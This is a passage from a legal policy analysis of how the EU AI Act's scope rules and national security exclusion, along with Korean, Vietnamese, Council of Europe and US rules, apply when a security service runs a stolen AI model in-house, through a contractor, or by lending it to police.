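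The service could base arguments on two phrases in Article 3. The first is in the definition of a "downstream provider", whose system integrates an AI model that is either its own or provided by another entity "based on contractual relations". A stolen model is neither, but the term describes a type of provider, and someone who falls outside it can still meet the main definition. The second is the requirement that a provider act "under its own name or trademark", since a covert system has no brand. But in its examples of in-house systems, the Commission treats the public authority as the provider without saying that the authority named the system. This suggests that the phrase mainly identifies who takes responsibility. Otherwise, any company could avoid a provider's duties by leaving its internal software unnamed.

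Under Article 25, a deployer "or other third-party" can also become a provider, but only of a high-risk system, the kind subject to the Act's strictest rules short of a ban. It takes over the provider's duties if it puts its name on such a system, substantially modifies it, or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. A thief could be a third party in this sense, but the article covers systems already on the market or in service, and the thief has taken only a model. The article is more likely to matter in the police case, if officers use a general analysis tool for one of the law enforcement purposes that the Act lists as high-risk.

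Slaughter and May's briefing *The EU AI Act* (2026) calls someone in this position an "accidental provider" and notes that many of the duties assume knowledge that a mere user lacks. Someone who stole the system would probably know even less. Under Article 25 as amended in July 2026, the original provider must give its successor documentation and technical access. Read literally, this could oblige a developer to help whoever had stolen and repurposed its system. A court would surely avoid that result, and a developer can escape the duty by clearly specifying that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one.

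### Whether a thief is a deployer

The case for treating the service as a deployer is stronger because it does not depend on who developed anything. The service uses an AI system professionally in the Union. It might object that it cannot use a system "under its authority" if it has no right to the model, but it would be strange if a state body could avoid the Act because of its own theft. The European Commission's guidelines explain authority as taking responsibility for the decision to deploy the system and for how it is used. That describes control, which a thief can have without legal title. The guidelines also say that criminal activity is not "purely personal", so a criminal cannot rely on the exemption for private users.

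A security service's first use of a finished system built on a stolen model would count as putting that system into service, even if the developer had never released the model. This answers a better objection, drawn from the same guidelines, which describe "use" as happening after a system has reached the market or been put into service. The security service could otherwise argue that neither had happened.

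In the contractor case, the service remains a deployer. According to the Commission, an organisation keeps that role when outside staff or contractors operate the system on its behalf and under its control. If the hosting company builds the analysis system and supplies it to the service for payment, it is a provider engaged in commercial activity, and the usual market concepts apply directly. A company that only rents out servers is harder to fit into the definitions. In the police case, the police are deployers. If the intelligence service built the system, it is the provider, because supplying a system to a deployer for first use also counts as putting it into service.

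None of these results depends on how the user obtained the model. The definitions concern development, supply, use, place and purpose, and do not mention ownership, a licence or the developer's consent. Stealing a model therefore neither takes the user outside the Act nor breaches it. Even with full access to the service's servers, an AI regulator would have to apply the same scope test to a stolen model as to a licensed one.

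The model's origin could still become relevant if a high-risk system was involved. Article 25(4) requires the provider of such a system to have a written agreement with the third party that supplies its model. A service using stolen weights would have no such agreement, though it could argue that the developer had not "supplied" anything. A recital in the 2026 amending law, on the grace period for older high-risk systems, also refers to systems "lawfully" placed on the market or put into service. "Lawfully" most naturally means in compliance with the product rules of the time, though a regulator might try to use the word against a stolen model.

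### When the model runs abroad

An EU service could not avoid the Act by running the stolen model on an ally's servers, because it would still be a deployer in the Union and point (b) applies wherever the computers are. Point (c) covers users based outside the Union when the output is used inside it. According to Slaughter and May, it is partly meant to stop organisations from sending European data abroad for processing and then bringing the results back.

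Suppose the security organ in the Chinese case runs its model in Beijing on messages intercepted in Europe. If only analysts in Beijing read the results, nobody uses the output in the Union, even though the people under surveillance live there. If the organ sends a summary to its officers in Brussels, who act on it, the clause fits. Pistillo gives a commercial equivalent, in which an overseas company shares an internal system's research results with its European staff. The clause would also fit if a foreign agency deliberately gave a European partner a summary written by the model.

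A leak would probably not trigger the Act's obligations by itself. Slaughter and May cite the Commission's transparency guidelines, which say that incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised downstream use should not be enough to do so. The firm complains that providers still do not know how to prove that a use was unauthorised. This is less of a problem for an intelligence agency that chooses its readers individually.

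Article 2(4) exempts foreign public authorities that use AI under agreements on law enforcement or judicial cooperation, provided there are adequate safeguards for fundamental rights. The exemption might cover a friendly police force, but it would not cover espionage. The European Commission notes that even where the exemption applies, European authorities remain accountable for their own use of the output.

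The clause would be very hard to enforce against a foreign service. European officials cannot inspect a server room in Beijing, and they would have to learn both that a report had reached Europe and that an AI system had produced it. They would have a better chance of enforcing the clause against a European recipient, whose copy of the report is at least within their territory.

### The rules in force in December 2026

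The Digital Omnibus on AI (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026) amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026. It changed the timetable but not Article 2(1) or the definitions of provider, deployer, placing on the market and putting into service. The 2 December 2026 dates in the table come from *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

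| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Original list of prohibited practices; staff training in AI | 2 February 2025 |
| General-purpose models (models already on the market by then have until August 2027) | 2 August 2025 |
| Transparency duties; general enforcement powers | 2 August 2026 |
| Bans on AI-made intimate images without consent and child abuse material; marking of output from older generative systems | 2 December 2026 |
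| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, including law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Even if the Act fully covered a security service's secret in-house use of a stolen model, it would require very little. Software that translates, searches and summarises messages does not obviously fall under any prohibition or high-risk category. The European Commission says that the Act sets no obligations for minimal-risk systems, and it cites an early estimate that 85% of AI systems would be unregulated. The service would have to support its staff's understanding of AI, a duty that the Omnibus softened. As a provider, it would also have to make sure that users knew they were dealing with AI and put machine-readable marks on generated text. According to Slaughter and May, the Commission's guidance exempts translations and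 texts of up to 200 tokens, so the Act's main requirement might be to mark the longer summaries.

The prohibitions are stricter, and they apply regardless of when the system entered service. For example, they would cover a security service that used the model to predict, solely from a personality profile, whether someone would commit a crime. But they concern what the user does with the system, so whether a practice is prohibited does not depend on whether the model is stolen or licensed. Using a stolen model for translation is therefore not a prohibited practice.

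In the police case, more duties would apply from December 2027. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties for law enforcement uses from August 2026 to that date, according to the National Law Review. These duties require a provider to manage risks, keep logs, arrange human oversight and register the system in an EU database. A system already in use by then may be exempt for longer if its design does not change significantly. According to the Commission's list of questions, which predates the Omnibus, older high-risk systems used by public authorities had until 2030 to comply.

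The Commission's AI Office shares enforcement with national market surveillance authorities, which check whether products meet EU rules. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office has exclusive authority over most systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. If an American company developed the model and a European service built the system, the national authority supervises the system. If the service retrained the model extensively, the case could move to the AI Office because the service might then count as the developer of both model and system, though systems from law enforcement authorities are among the exceptions. The national authority may not be ready, since the European Parliament and Council gave the slow creation of national authorities as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

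The AI Office can enter an operator's premises in the Union, copy records, question staff and order access to an AI system. Where national law requires a judge's permission for an inspection, the Office must obtain it. If the Office needs access to a public authority's data or system, the national market surveillance authority must assist. To open a formal investigation, the Office needs reasonable grounds to suspect a breach. Those grounds may be hard to find for a minimal-risk system used covertly, because it appears in no EU register and the people whose messages it reads do not know they have reason to complain.

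If an authority found a breach, it could in principle have the system taken out of service. The Act's definition of a recall includes disabling a system's use or returning it to its provider. If a security service built an analysis system in-house around stolen weights, the provider would be the service itself, not the American company that trained the model.

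## The national security exclusion in the EU AI Act

Under the AI Act's ordinary rules, an intelligence service that built an analysis system around a stolen model would probably be both the provider and the deployer of that system. However, Article 2(3) excludes the system if the service uses it only for national security. The exclusion depends on the purpose of the use, regardless of who the user is, so the Act can still cover the same software when police use it for law enforcement.

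### The wording of Article 2(3)

Article 2 of the EU AI Act deals with national security in three clauses, none of which changed in July 2026. Under the competence clause, the Act does not apply outside the scope of EU law or affect member states' powers over national security. The purpose clause excludes AI systems "where and in so far" as someone markets them, puts them into service or uses them exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The output clause excludes systems that are neither on the market nor in service in the Union, if their output is used in the Union exclusively for those purposes.

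For a European service with a stolen model, the purpose clause matters most. The EU AI Act's *Recital 24* helps with its wording.

"Exclusively" can be read in two ways. On a strict reading, a single police search would end the exclusion for the whole system, because it would no longer serve only national security. On a looser reading, each use counts separately, and spying stays outside the Act even if detectives use the same software. The words "where and in so far" support the looser reading. So does the recital, under which a system sold for civilian or police work leaves the Act's scope when someone uses it for national security. However, a provider that supplies a system both for national security and for another purpose, such as policing, must make it comply with the Act.

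The recital's opening sentence omits the word "exclusively". A government might therefore argue that the exclusion covers a use connected mainly with intelligence, but the article includes the word and takes precedence over the recital.

"With or without modification" means that the exclusion covers a service's use of ordinary commercial software, altered or not, as well as purpose-built military products. It can therefore cover intelligence use of a stolen model that the developer made for general customers, even if the service heavily retrains it.

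The European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, a set of questions and answers about the Act, describes the exemption as covering systems "exclusively designed" for military, defence or national security purposes. The phrase is probably a loose summary, since the purpose clause does not mention design. Taken literally, it would mean that the exemption does not cover a stolen commercial model, because nobody designed the model for spying.

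The exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity", so it covers private companies that do national security work. For the same reason, a security service is not exempt by status alone. If an intelligence agency used AI to rate its canteen staff, that would look like an employment use, which the Act regulates strictly.

A security service that retrained a stolen model so heavily that it counted as the model's provider would probably not have a provider's duties for that model. The purpose clause covers AI systems without mentioning AI models, whereas two research exemptions in the same article name both. But the model would come under the Act only because the service had put its own system into service, and the exclusion takes that step outside the Act. The competence clause would also protect the service.

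### Mixed uses and the police

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited AI practices apply the exclusion to several situations, most of them involving remote biometric identification, usually facial recognition at a distance. If an intelligence agency asks a private operator to use live facial recognition to gather intelligence, the Act does not apply. If a company offers the same technology to both police forces and security services, the system is "dual-use" and the company must make it comply with the Act, but the security service can still use it for national security without following the Act.

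Under recital 24, a system built for national security comes within the Act if it is later used, even temporarily, for policing, public security or humanitarian work. Whoever uses it for the new purpose has to make sure that it complies, and the Commission adds that they must check this before the new use begins.

Under the guidelines, the Act covers AI systems whenever the police or other authorities use them to prevent, detect, investigate or prosecute crime, or to protect public security. It also covers the activities of Europol and Frontex, the EU's police and border agencies. Two weeks before the guidelines appeared, Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann (2025) warned in *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* that police could put protests under AI surveillance if they had national security concerns. On the Commission's reading, a police force could not exempt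 its crowd surveillance from the Act simply by citing national security.

It is still hard to tell what counts as national security. Under the EU Court of Justice's definition, which the Commission uses, national security covers the state's interest in protecting its essential functions and the fundamental interests of society. This includes preventing and punishing activities, such as terrorism, that could seriously destabilise a country's constitutional, political, economic or social structures. The Court has held that neither road safety nor the administration of justice qualifies.

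EU law does cover public security, which has almost the same definition as national security. Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou (2024), in *National Security and New Forms of Surveillance*, note that the Court's descriptions of public security also mention the functioning of institutions, the survival of the population and military interests. Terrorism falls under both. The Court distinguishes the two by the nature and seriousness of the threat, and a threat to national security must be genuine and present, or at least foreseeable. Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou conclude that the real difference may be timing, since the Court describes the risks to public security as general and permanent.

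A test based on purpose is difficult to apply to software. An analyst might use the same model to search the same intercepts first for signs of a planned bombing and then for evidence against the people who supplied the explosives, and the suspects could be the same in both searches. Intelligence and police officers also work together on terrorism, so the user's employer does not establish the purpose either.

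### How national security entered the text

The European Commission's original proposal excluded only military systems, and the governments of the member states added an exclusion for national security. *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)*, a position paper from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, compares the proposal with the first compromise text from the Council of the European Union, where those governments negotiate. The Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) set out its later negotiating position. In *The Member States’ Wish List*, Henning published a leaked text that the Council put forward during the final talks with the European Parliament.

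| Date | Text | Purposes that took a system out of the Act |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposal | Military |
| Late 2021 | First Council compromise | Military, national security |
| November 2022 | Council negotiating position | Military, defence, national security |
| December 2023 | Council text in the final talks | Military, defence |
| 2024 | Act as adopted | Military, defence, national security |

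The leaked December text protected national security only through a competence clause like the one in the final Act. According to eucrim's *Spotlight AI Act*, the political deal had the same structure when the negotiators announced it. The adopted law then restored national security to the purpose clause. This makes the exclusion more secure, because the purpose clause directly removes the use of AI for national security from the Act. With the competence clause alone, a service would have to show that its use of AI fell within powers that the EU treaties reserve to the member states, and the Court of Justice has the last word on those powers.

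ECNL later complained that negotiators had introduced a blanket exemption in the last stages of opaque talks. The complaint fairly describes the final wording, but the governments had wanted such an exemption since 2021. Recital 24 is almost identical to a recital in the Council's 2022 position. Maggiore and colleagues found in Council minutes from November 2022 that France wanted to keep the exclusion of security and defence "at all costs". Eight other governments, including Italy and Finland, supported the French position at a later meeting. Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, judged that the Council had the advantage on the day the final talks dealt with security. A source in the Parliament told Maggiore and colleagues that the Parliament had lost one of the toughest battles of the negotiations.

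### Whether the exclusion is valid

Legal researcher Plixavra Vogiatzoglou argues in *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that the exclusion contradicts the case law of the EU Court of Justice. The Court reads security exceptions to EU law narrowly. In La Quadrature du Net, a 2020 ruling on telecoms data, it limited the national security exception to purely governmental action, but the AI Act's exclusion also covers private companies. Vogiatzoglou treats the case law as part of the EU's primary law, which ranks above a regulation such as the AI Act, so the exclusion would arguably be unlawful where it covers private companies.

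The governments defend the exclusion by citing Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, under which national security remains "the sole responsibility of each Member State". On this view, an EU law that stays out of national security breaks no rule. It also should not matter whether a state uses its own staff or hires a company, since the responsibility is the same. Recital 24 adds that national security work has its own operational needs and national rules.

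There is good authority for the strict reading. Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou trace a line of cases in which the Court refused to let a state set aside EU law merely by invoking national security, and required it to show specifically why it needed the exception. But those states wanted to escape obligations that EU law already placed on them, whereas the EU legislature chose not to create the obligation in the AI Act. A state that relies on the exclusion still has to show that its purpose is national security, but it does not have to justify a departure from the Act.

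The distinction between governments and private companies is harder to transfer. La Quadrature du Net and a companion case, Privacy International, concerned national laws that required telecoms companies to keep data about their customers' communications or pass it to security agencies. The EU's ePrivacy Directive, which protects the confidentiality of communications, does not apply to state activities in areas such as state security, but one of its articles allows states to restrict privacy for national security. The Court reasoned that this permission would be pointless if the directive did not cover the resulting national laws. Those laws also necessarily involved data processing by the companies, which the directive regulates. EU law therefore covered the duties placed on the companies but not action by the intelligence services alone.

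Unlike the directive, the AI Act has no general permission to restrict its rules for national security, from which a court could infer that the rules apply to begin with. The Act also excludes activities "regardless of the type of entity" carrying them out, whereas the directive excluded activities of the state. This wording was probably deliberate. The Council had proposed a similar formula in 2021 for a new ePrivacy law, and Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou think the Court's rulings most likely prompted the AI Act version too.

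Even lawyers who welcome the Court's results have doubts about extending them. *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* (2026), by Prabu and Wisniak of ECNL, lists as an open question whether rulings rooted in electronic communications can apply to AI systems. Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou call the Court's reasoning "far from robust". In 2009 the Court treated data retention as a commercial activity, separate from any later access by the authorities, and in 2016 it held that EU law covered the access as well. Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou would prefer a test based on whose data a service processes rather than on who processes it.

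A contractor that hosts a model for an intelligence service has also agreed to do part of the service's work, whereas the law forced the telecoms companies to use their ordinary business and their own customers' data for surveillance. The contractor is therefore easier to describe as an extension of the state, though it is still a business of the kind that EU market law normally covers.

The claim about primary law depends on the source of the Court's distinction. If it is only a reading of the ePrivacy Directive, the legislature was free to write the AI Act differently. Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou suggest that the case law is rooted in the rights to privacy and data protection in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which no regulation can override. But the EU had no evident duty to pass an AI law, and the exclusion leaves people with the privacy and data protection rights they had before.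 The Charter therefore seems unlikely to require the Act's particular documentation or registration rules to cover a spy agency's supplier.

The Court is therefore more likely to interpret the exclusion narrowly than to strike it down. It could do so by insisting on its own definition of national security, or by requiring proof that a company's work serves only that purpose.

Little of this affects the in-house case, because Vogiatzoglou accepts that purely governmental action is exempt. Stealing the model even helps the service keep the operation purely governmental, since a licence would involve a private company. Vogiatzoglou also expects suppliers to limit the exclusion in practice. Security agencies may lack the money and skill to build AI systems themselves, and companies may not find it profitable to make a separate version for national security alone. But a service that has stolen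 a frontier model depends much less on suppliers.

### Who decides that a use is for national security

A security service initially decides for itself whether the exclusion covers its system. The Act does not require anyone to declare that they are relying on the exclusion, so a service that considers its system exempt does not register it or tell a regulator about it. According to Vogiatzoglou, the European Commission and national authorities are responsible for keeping the exclusion within its limits until a case reaches the Court, and their approaches may differ considerably between countries.

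A market surveillance authority could probably ask for evidence that the national security exclusion applies. Otherwise any ministry could escape supervision by invoking it. The guidelines offer a partial parallel in the exemption for foreign authorities that cooperate with European police, where the Commission expects market surveillance authorities to assess whether the required safeguards are adequate. So the Commission does not think only the exempted body can judge the Act's limits. But it gives the authorities no comparable task for national security.

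The service could immediately challenge the authority's powers, which come from the Act, by arguing that the Act does not apply. To check that claim, the authority would need to see how analysts used the system, and the service would call that information secret. A national court could settle the dispute and, if the meaning of the exclusion was in doubt, refer the question to the Court of Justice. ECNL's *Packed with loopholes* (2024) also finds it unclear how anyone could verify or challenge a claim that a use of AI is justified on national security grounds.

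Courts sometimes reject governments' national security claims. Prabu and Wisniak describe BOSCO, a Spanish system that decides who gets help with electricity bills. Civio, a civil society organisation, asked for its source code in 2018, and the government refused, partly on national security grounds. In 2025 Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to provide access. The government of Serbia, which is outside the EU, gave a similar reason for refusing the equality commissioner access to a social benefits algorithm.

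Both disputes concerned welfare systems that the public knew about, and the claim that the systems affected national security was weak, yet the BOSCO case still took seven years. If only intelligence analysts use a stolen model, there is nobody like Civio to make the request, and the national security claim would usually be much stronger.

The European Commission can also take a government to court for breaking EU law, but it relies largely on complaints, the press and the governments themselves for information. Prabu and Wisniak report that ECNL and two other organisations have urged it to start proceedings against Hungary over the use of facial recognition on protesters. Hungary had not invoked the national security exclusion at the time, and the protesters could at least have known about the policy.

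### Whose national security counts

Article 2(3) leaves open whether the exclusion covers foreign states. The competence clause mentions only the member states, but the purpose and output clauses refer to "national security purposes" without specifying which country's.

If the organ in the Chinese case sent a summary from its stolen model to officers in Brussels, it could argue that they used the summary exclusively for China's national security, which fits the literal wording of the output clause.

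A court would probably reject this argument. Recital 24 justifies the national security exclusion by the responsibility that the EU treaties leave to member states, a justification that does not apply to China. The Commission also treats the activities of Europol and Frontex as falling within the Act, although both agencies do security work. This suggests that the exclusion protects the member states' own powers rather than security work in general. Reading the exclusion strictly, as an exception, would lead to the same result.

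The answer would make little practical difference to the Chinese security service, because a European government that found its officers would treat them as spies rather than apply the AI Act.

Intelligence sharing between allies is a more realistic case for the output clause. If an American agency gives a European service an AI-written summary about a terrorist plot, the European service uses that output for its own country's national security. The clause then clearly applies, wherever the model ran and whoever made it. An ally could therefore run a stolen model abroad and share the results without the Act applying to either service.

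The purpose clause also has no nationality requirement for the entity that does the work. A lawyer for the conservative group in the European Parliament told Maggiore and colleagues that France could ask the Chinese government to take satellite pictures and sell France the data. The example is far-fetched, but it fits the wording because the purpose would be France's national security.

### The case for and against the exclusion

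In *Packed with loopholes*, ECNL and two partner organisations warn that the exclusion makes national security a largely "digital rights-free zone". A government could invoke it to introduce a system that the Act otherwise bans, such as mass biometric surveillance, without any of the Act's technical or human rights safeguards. They say governments, including France's and Hungary's, have already used national security to justify wider police surveillance powers. They also blame the Act for encouraging a similar exemption in the Council of Europe's AI convention, a separate treaty on AI and human rights.

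In an earlier position paper, endorsed by seven other organisations, ECNL disputes that the Act would interfere with national security policy. It argues that states would still choose their own policies, and that the Act would only set basic requirements, such as accuracy, robustness and security, which matter most where a mistake could lead to someone's arrest or death. ECNL also argues that nobody can know in advance that a technology will serve only national security, because developers do not build separate systems for bomb threats and drug gangs. Its main example is Pegasus, spyware that governments have used well beyond its stated purpose. ECNL wanted EU law, including the Charter, to continue to apply, with exemptions only where necessary and proportionate.

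The case for the exclusion is also strong. The Act's supervisors rely on registration, technical documents, incident reports and inspections. Wide access to these is useful for a medical device, but for an intelligence system each one spreads knowledge of what the service can do. An enemy who learns which model the service's analysts use can look for ways to deceive that model. Most product regulators also lack the security clearance to handle such information and the experience to judge whether an operation needed a particular tool. Supervisors appointed under national intelligence law can have both.

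The exclusion does not authorise any practice. Anton Ekker, a Dutch lawyer who describes himself as very critical of the state's use of algorithms, told Maggiore and colleagues that an exception in the Act does not make a practice legal, because national and constitutional laws still protect fundamental rights. Rosamunde van Brakel, a Brussels academic, replied in the same article that oversight under these laws usually begins only after a violation. The people affected are often in no position to complain, or do not expect anyone to take their complaint seriously.

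The exclusion matters a great deal for live facial recognition, which the Act otherwise forbids the police to use except in narrow circumstances. It matters much less for a system that translates and summarises messages. The Act would impose few duties on such a system anyway, and none of them would prohibit the use of stolen weights.

ECNL's complaint about verification is harder to answer. The Act leaves each member state to decide whether anyone checks that a system is in fact an intelligence system. Governments have good reasons to keep a product regulator away from their intelligence systems, but those reasons do not explain why nobody should do this check. A cleared judge or an oversight body could do it without publishing anything.

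### The in-house case

In the in-house case, the exclusion covers most of what the service does with the stolen model. Analysts who search intercepted messages for terrorist plots or foreign military threats are pursuing national security even under the Court's strict definition. The theft makes no difference, because the purpose clause does not require the user to have obtained the system lawfully.

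The exclusion may not cover everything intelligence services do, since some also work on organised crime or gather information for trade negotiations. The Court distinguishes threats to national security from the general risk of serious crime, and trade negotiations rarely threaten to destabilise a country. Because the exclusion applies only "where and in so far" as a system is used for national security, the Act would then still cover these other uses, even if the same analysts also used the system for national security work.

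This limits the law, but it is unlikely to lead to regulatory review. The regulator would have to discover a secret system, show that part of its work was not national security, and then enforce the few duties that apply to translation and search software. In-house use therefore fails the scope test for core intelligence work, which the Act does not cover, and the knowledge test for almost everything else, which the regulator would not know about.

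### The contractor case

A company that hosts the stolen model for the service is also outside the Act, as long as it acts only for national security. This is the plain meaning of the purpose clause, and the European Commission's guidelines confirm it with the example of a private operator working for an intelligence agency. The guidelines are not binding, however, and Vogiatzoglou's argument is strongest here because a private company is involved. If the Court accepted that argument, the company would have to follow the same rules as any other provider or deployer.

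If the company sold the same analysis system to a bank or a police force, it would be supplying a dual-use system and would have to make it comply with the Act. An inspector examining the commercial product could then find the stolen weights on the company's servers, possibly before a court ruling. The inspector can enter the company's premises, and its staff may not know why the weights are sensitive.

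Even so, the inspector would have authority over the system only as a commercial product. The contract with the service would stay excluded, and the company could refuse to discuss it. An inspector who suspected theft could tell the police or the developer if secrecy rules allowed it, but the AI Act would not require the service to give up its copy. A careful service would avoid the risk by choosing a contractor with no other customers for the system.

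### The police case

The Act clearly applies again when the service lends its system to the police for criminal investigations. Under Recital 24, a national security system comes within scope when it is used for law enforcement, even temporarily. The police must then ensure that the system complies. If the service built the system for both purposes, it is also responsible as the provider.

The police might argue that the system falls outside the Act because a terrorism investigation is a matter of national security. The Court's definition of national security mentions terrorism, but terrorism is also a serious crime, and the Commission considers the Act to cover every AI system that the authorities use to investigate or prosecute crime. The argument might succeed if officers were helping the intelligence service to stop an imminent attack. It would be much weaker if they were preparing a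 case for trial, and it would fail in a burglary or fraud investigation.

How much the Act then requires depends on the task. Apart from the bans, the main duties start in December 2027 and apply to law enforcement uses on the high-risk list, such as assessing the reliability of evidence or profiling people during an investigation. Searching and summarising messages may not be on that list. The Commission's 2021 proposal had included crime analytics, meaning software that searches large data sets for unknown patterns or hidden relationships, which would have described much of what detectives might do with a stolen language model. The Council deleted this entry in its 2022 position, and it is absent from the final list.

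If the use is high-risk, the police will have to register it, but in a non-public database. Amnesty International's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024), a joint statement with other organisations, objects to this and adds that the police can avoid reporting the results of a fundamental rights assessment to the market surveillance authority for "exceptional reasons of public security". The authority should still learn more about this use than it would about the in-house system, provided the police fill in the forms honestly.

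The police may not know that the model is stolen. But the Commission expects them to check the system before they use it, so they would have to ask the service what the system is and how it works. If the service refused to answer, the police could not properly confirm that the system complied. It could also lie or explain where the weights came from. Each answer creates some risk for the service, since the secret would depend on people who may have to testify in court.

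The police case therefore passes the scope test and, formally, the authority test. The regulator has a fair chance of learning that the police use an AI system, but less chance of learning where the model came from. If it found a breach, it could order the police to stop using the system, but it could not make the security service delete the weights, because the analysts' use would still be for national security. The analysts could keep using the stolen model after the police had lost access.

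## Other countries: statutory exclusions, internal directives and bans on foreign models

Some other countries, like the EU, exclude intelligence work from their AI laws. Where a country's AI law excludes the security services, the remaining rules are mostly ones the government writes for its own agencies, and many are secret. The United States has published enough of its rules to examine closely. Congress has also banned some Chinese AI from American defence and intelligence systems, so the country is a direct test of whether a domestic rule can govern which model a spy agency runs.

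### How common exclusions are

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) compares the rules on general-purpose AI in nineteen national legal systems and the EU. It defines middle powers as places with some influence over how AI is used but no frontier developer of their own, which excludes the United States and China. The sample includes France, Germany, the United Kingdom, Kenya, Peru and South Korea.

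Five researchers collected the rules from official texts, not summaries, between 8 June and 30 July 2026. They looked for provisions in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. If they completed the search in an area and found nothing, they recorded a "confirmed absence". If they could not complete the search, they marked the area as uncertain. Outside experts then checked the results for each jurisdiction.

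The researchers left out all defence and national security instruments. They explain that AI laws often exclude these fields, that exclusions like the EU's recur across the sample, and that the agencies work under separate rules, which governments often do not publish. Outsiders cannot tell an unpublished rule from one that does not exist, so any count would have been incomplete.

The study therefore supports the claim that exclusions are common but does not show how many of the twenty jurisdictions have one. Its other limits are that it is a working paper, that AI models helped extract much of the data, and that the choice of jurisdictions partly reflects the languages the team could read.

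Unpublished rules are a bigger problem here than the missing count. A researcher can confirm that a country has no public rule on reporting AI incidents, but cannot confirm that its foreign intelligence service has no rule on where its models come from, because such a rule may be unpublished. Critics therefore cannot infer from a government's silence that its spies are unregulated, but the government can hardly expect people to rely on rules they have never seen.

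The findings on civilian AI suggest that repealing the exclusions would have a limited effect, because in most jurisdictions outside the EU it would bring security services under guidance rather than enforceable duties. Schwab and colleagues found that only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. No jurisdiction outside the EU legally required model developers to evaluate their models, and almost none of the evaluation bodies had the power to act on what they found.

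### How other exclusions are worded

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, does not apply to AI designated by presidential decree that is developed and used only for national defence or national security. Read literally, "developed and used" could mean that the Act still covers a stolen commercial model, because its developer made it for ordinary customers. The security service using it would answer that it had developed the surrounding system only for security work. The EU's exclusion avoids this dispute because it covers systems used for national security even if they were developed for other purposes. The decree also lets the Korean government set the exclusion's scope, whereas a European service initially decides for itself whether it is exempt.

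Even if the Korean exclusion did not apply, the Act's main duties might not apply to an agency that runs a copied model for its own analysts. Those duties fall on those who develop AI or use it to supply products and services, and such an agency does not clearly do either. China's rules raise a similar difficulty, because a system without public users falls outside them and needs no exemption.

Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, excludes AI activities that serve only defence, security or cryptographic purposes. A single ministry runs both the police and the main domestic security service, so if that service lent a stolen model to detectives, it would be harder than in the EU to tell when security work had ended and policing had begun.

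The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, a 2024 treaty open to countries outside Europe, has an optional exception for national security. Under Article 3, a state does not have to apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that those activities respect international law, including human rights law, and the state's democratic institutions. A government could still choose to apply the treaty to its intelligence agencies. The treaty does not cover national defence.

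The reference to human rights law prevents a state from treating the exception as permission, though it adds no new duty. As Vogiatzoglou points out on Verfassungsblog, the European Convention on Human Rights has no general exclusion for national security, and the AI treaty's explanatory report lists the Convention among the obligations that continue to bind states. A service that used a stolen model to read private messages would still have to respect the writers' privacy. The American company that lost the model would gain little, since the treaty is about human rights, democracy and the rule of law rather than stolen software.

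### The American framework of 2024

The easiest way to test the American rules is to reverse the in-house case. Suppose an American intelligence agency runs a model stolen from a foreign company, perhaps Chinese or French, again to translate, search and summarise intercepted messages.

In October 2024 the White House (2024) issued National Security Memorandum 25, President Biden's policy on AI in national security, with a classified annex. The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) set out the detailed rules for agencies. These applied to AI in "national security systems", the government computer systems that handle intelligence, military command, weapons or classified information.

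The framework covered AI that the government, or someone acting for it, developed, used or procured. Because it included the word "used", it applied regardless of who developed the model, whether anyone placed it on a market or how the agency obtained it. This avoided most of the difficulties in the EU AI Act. The framework would have covered the stolen model on the agency's own servers and on a contractor's.

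It banned some uses outright. Agencies could not, for example, track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, or infer someone's religion from biometric data alone. They also could not circulate intelligence reports based solely on AI output without a clear warning to readers, a ban that would have affected even a modest analysis system. A more general ban covered any use of AI that broke domestic or international law. Only this last ban might have concerned a model's origin, and government lawyers could have argued that any illegality lay in the copying rather than the later use.

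Stricter rules applied to "high-impact" uses, where AI output was a principal basis for a decision or action that could create significant risks, for instance to national security, civil liberties or safety. The examples included classifying someone as a suspected terrorist when this could affect their liberty or immigration status, and using AI alone to produce finished intelligence analysis. A system that chose which people to put on a watchlist would probably have qualified, but a translation tool normally would not.

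Before a high-impact use, an agency had to weigh the benefits against the risks, test the system in realistic conditions and, where practicable, have it evaluated by someone not directly involved in its development. An agency that could not see a model's training data had to obtain a description from the provider, which would be difficult if the agency had stolen the model. Agencies also needed a process for senior leaders to approve uses that could harm America's reputation or foreign policy interests, and using a model stolen from a French company could easily do so.

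The framework also made it more likely that someone in the agency would learn of the model. Agencies had to review every existing or planned use of AI to decide whether it was high-impact, so even the translation tool should have had a brief review. Each agency needed a chief AI officer, a governance board that included legal, cybersecurity and privacy officials, and a way for staff to report misuse. But the annual inventory that agencies sent to the president's national security adviser listed only high-impact uses.

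An agency that only wanted to study the stolen model might have avoided these rules. The framework did not govern most basic and applied research, or evaluations of an AI application whose provider was a potential target of a "national security action". Analyzing a Chinese company's unreleased model to see how advanced it was could plausibly have fallen under one of these exceptions, but using it every day to read intercepts would not have.

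An agency's chief AI officer could waive the safeguards for high-impact uses, but not the outright bans. A waiver lasted up to a year and could be renewed. The officer had to explain in writing why a safeguard would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, unacceptably impede critical operations, or cause exceptionally grave damage to national security. The officer could not delegate the decision and had to report each waiver to the head of the department and the national security adviser within three days. The public would have learned only how many waivers had been granted and how many were still active.

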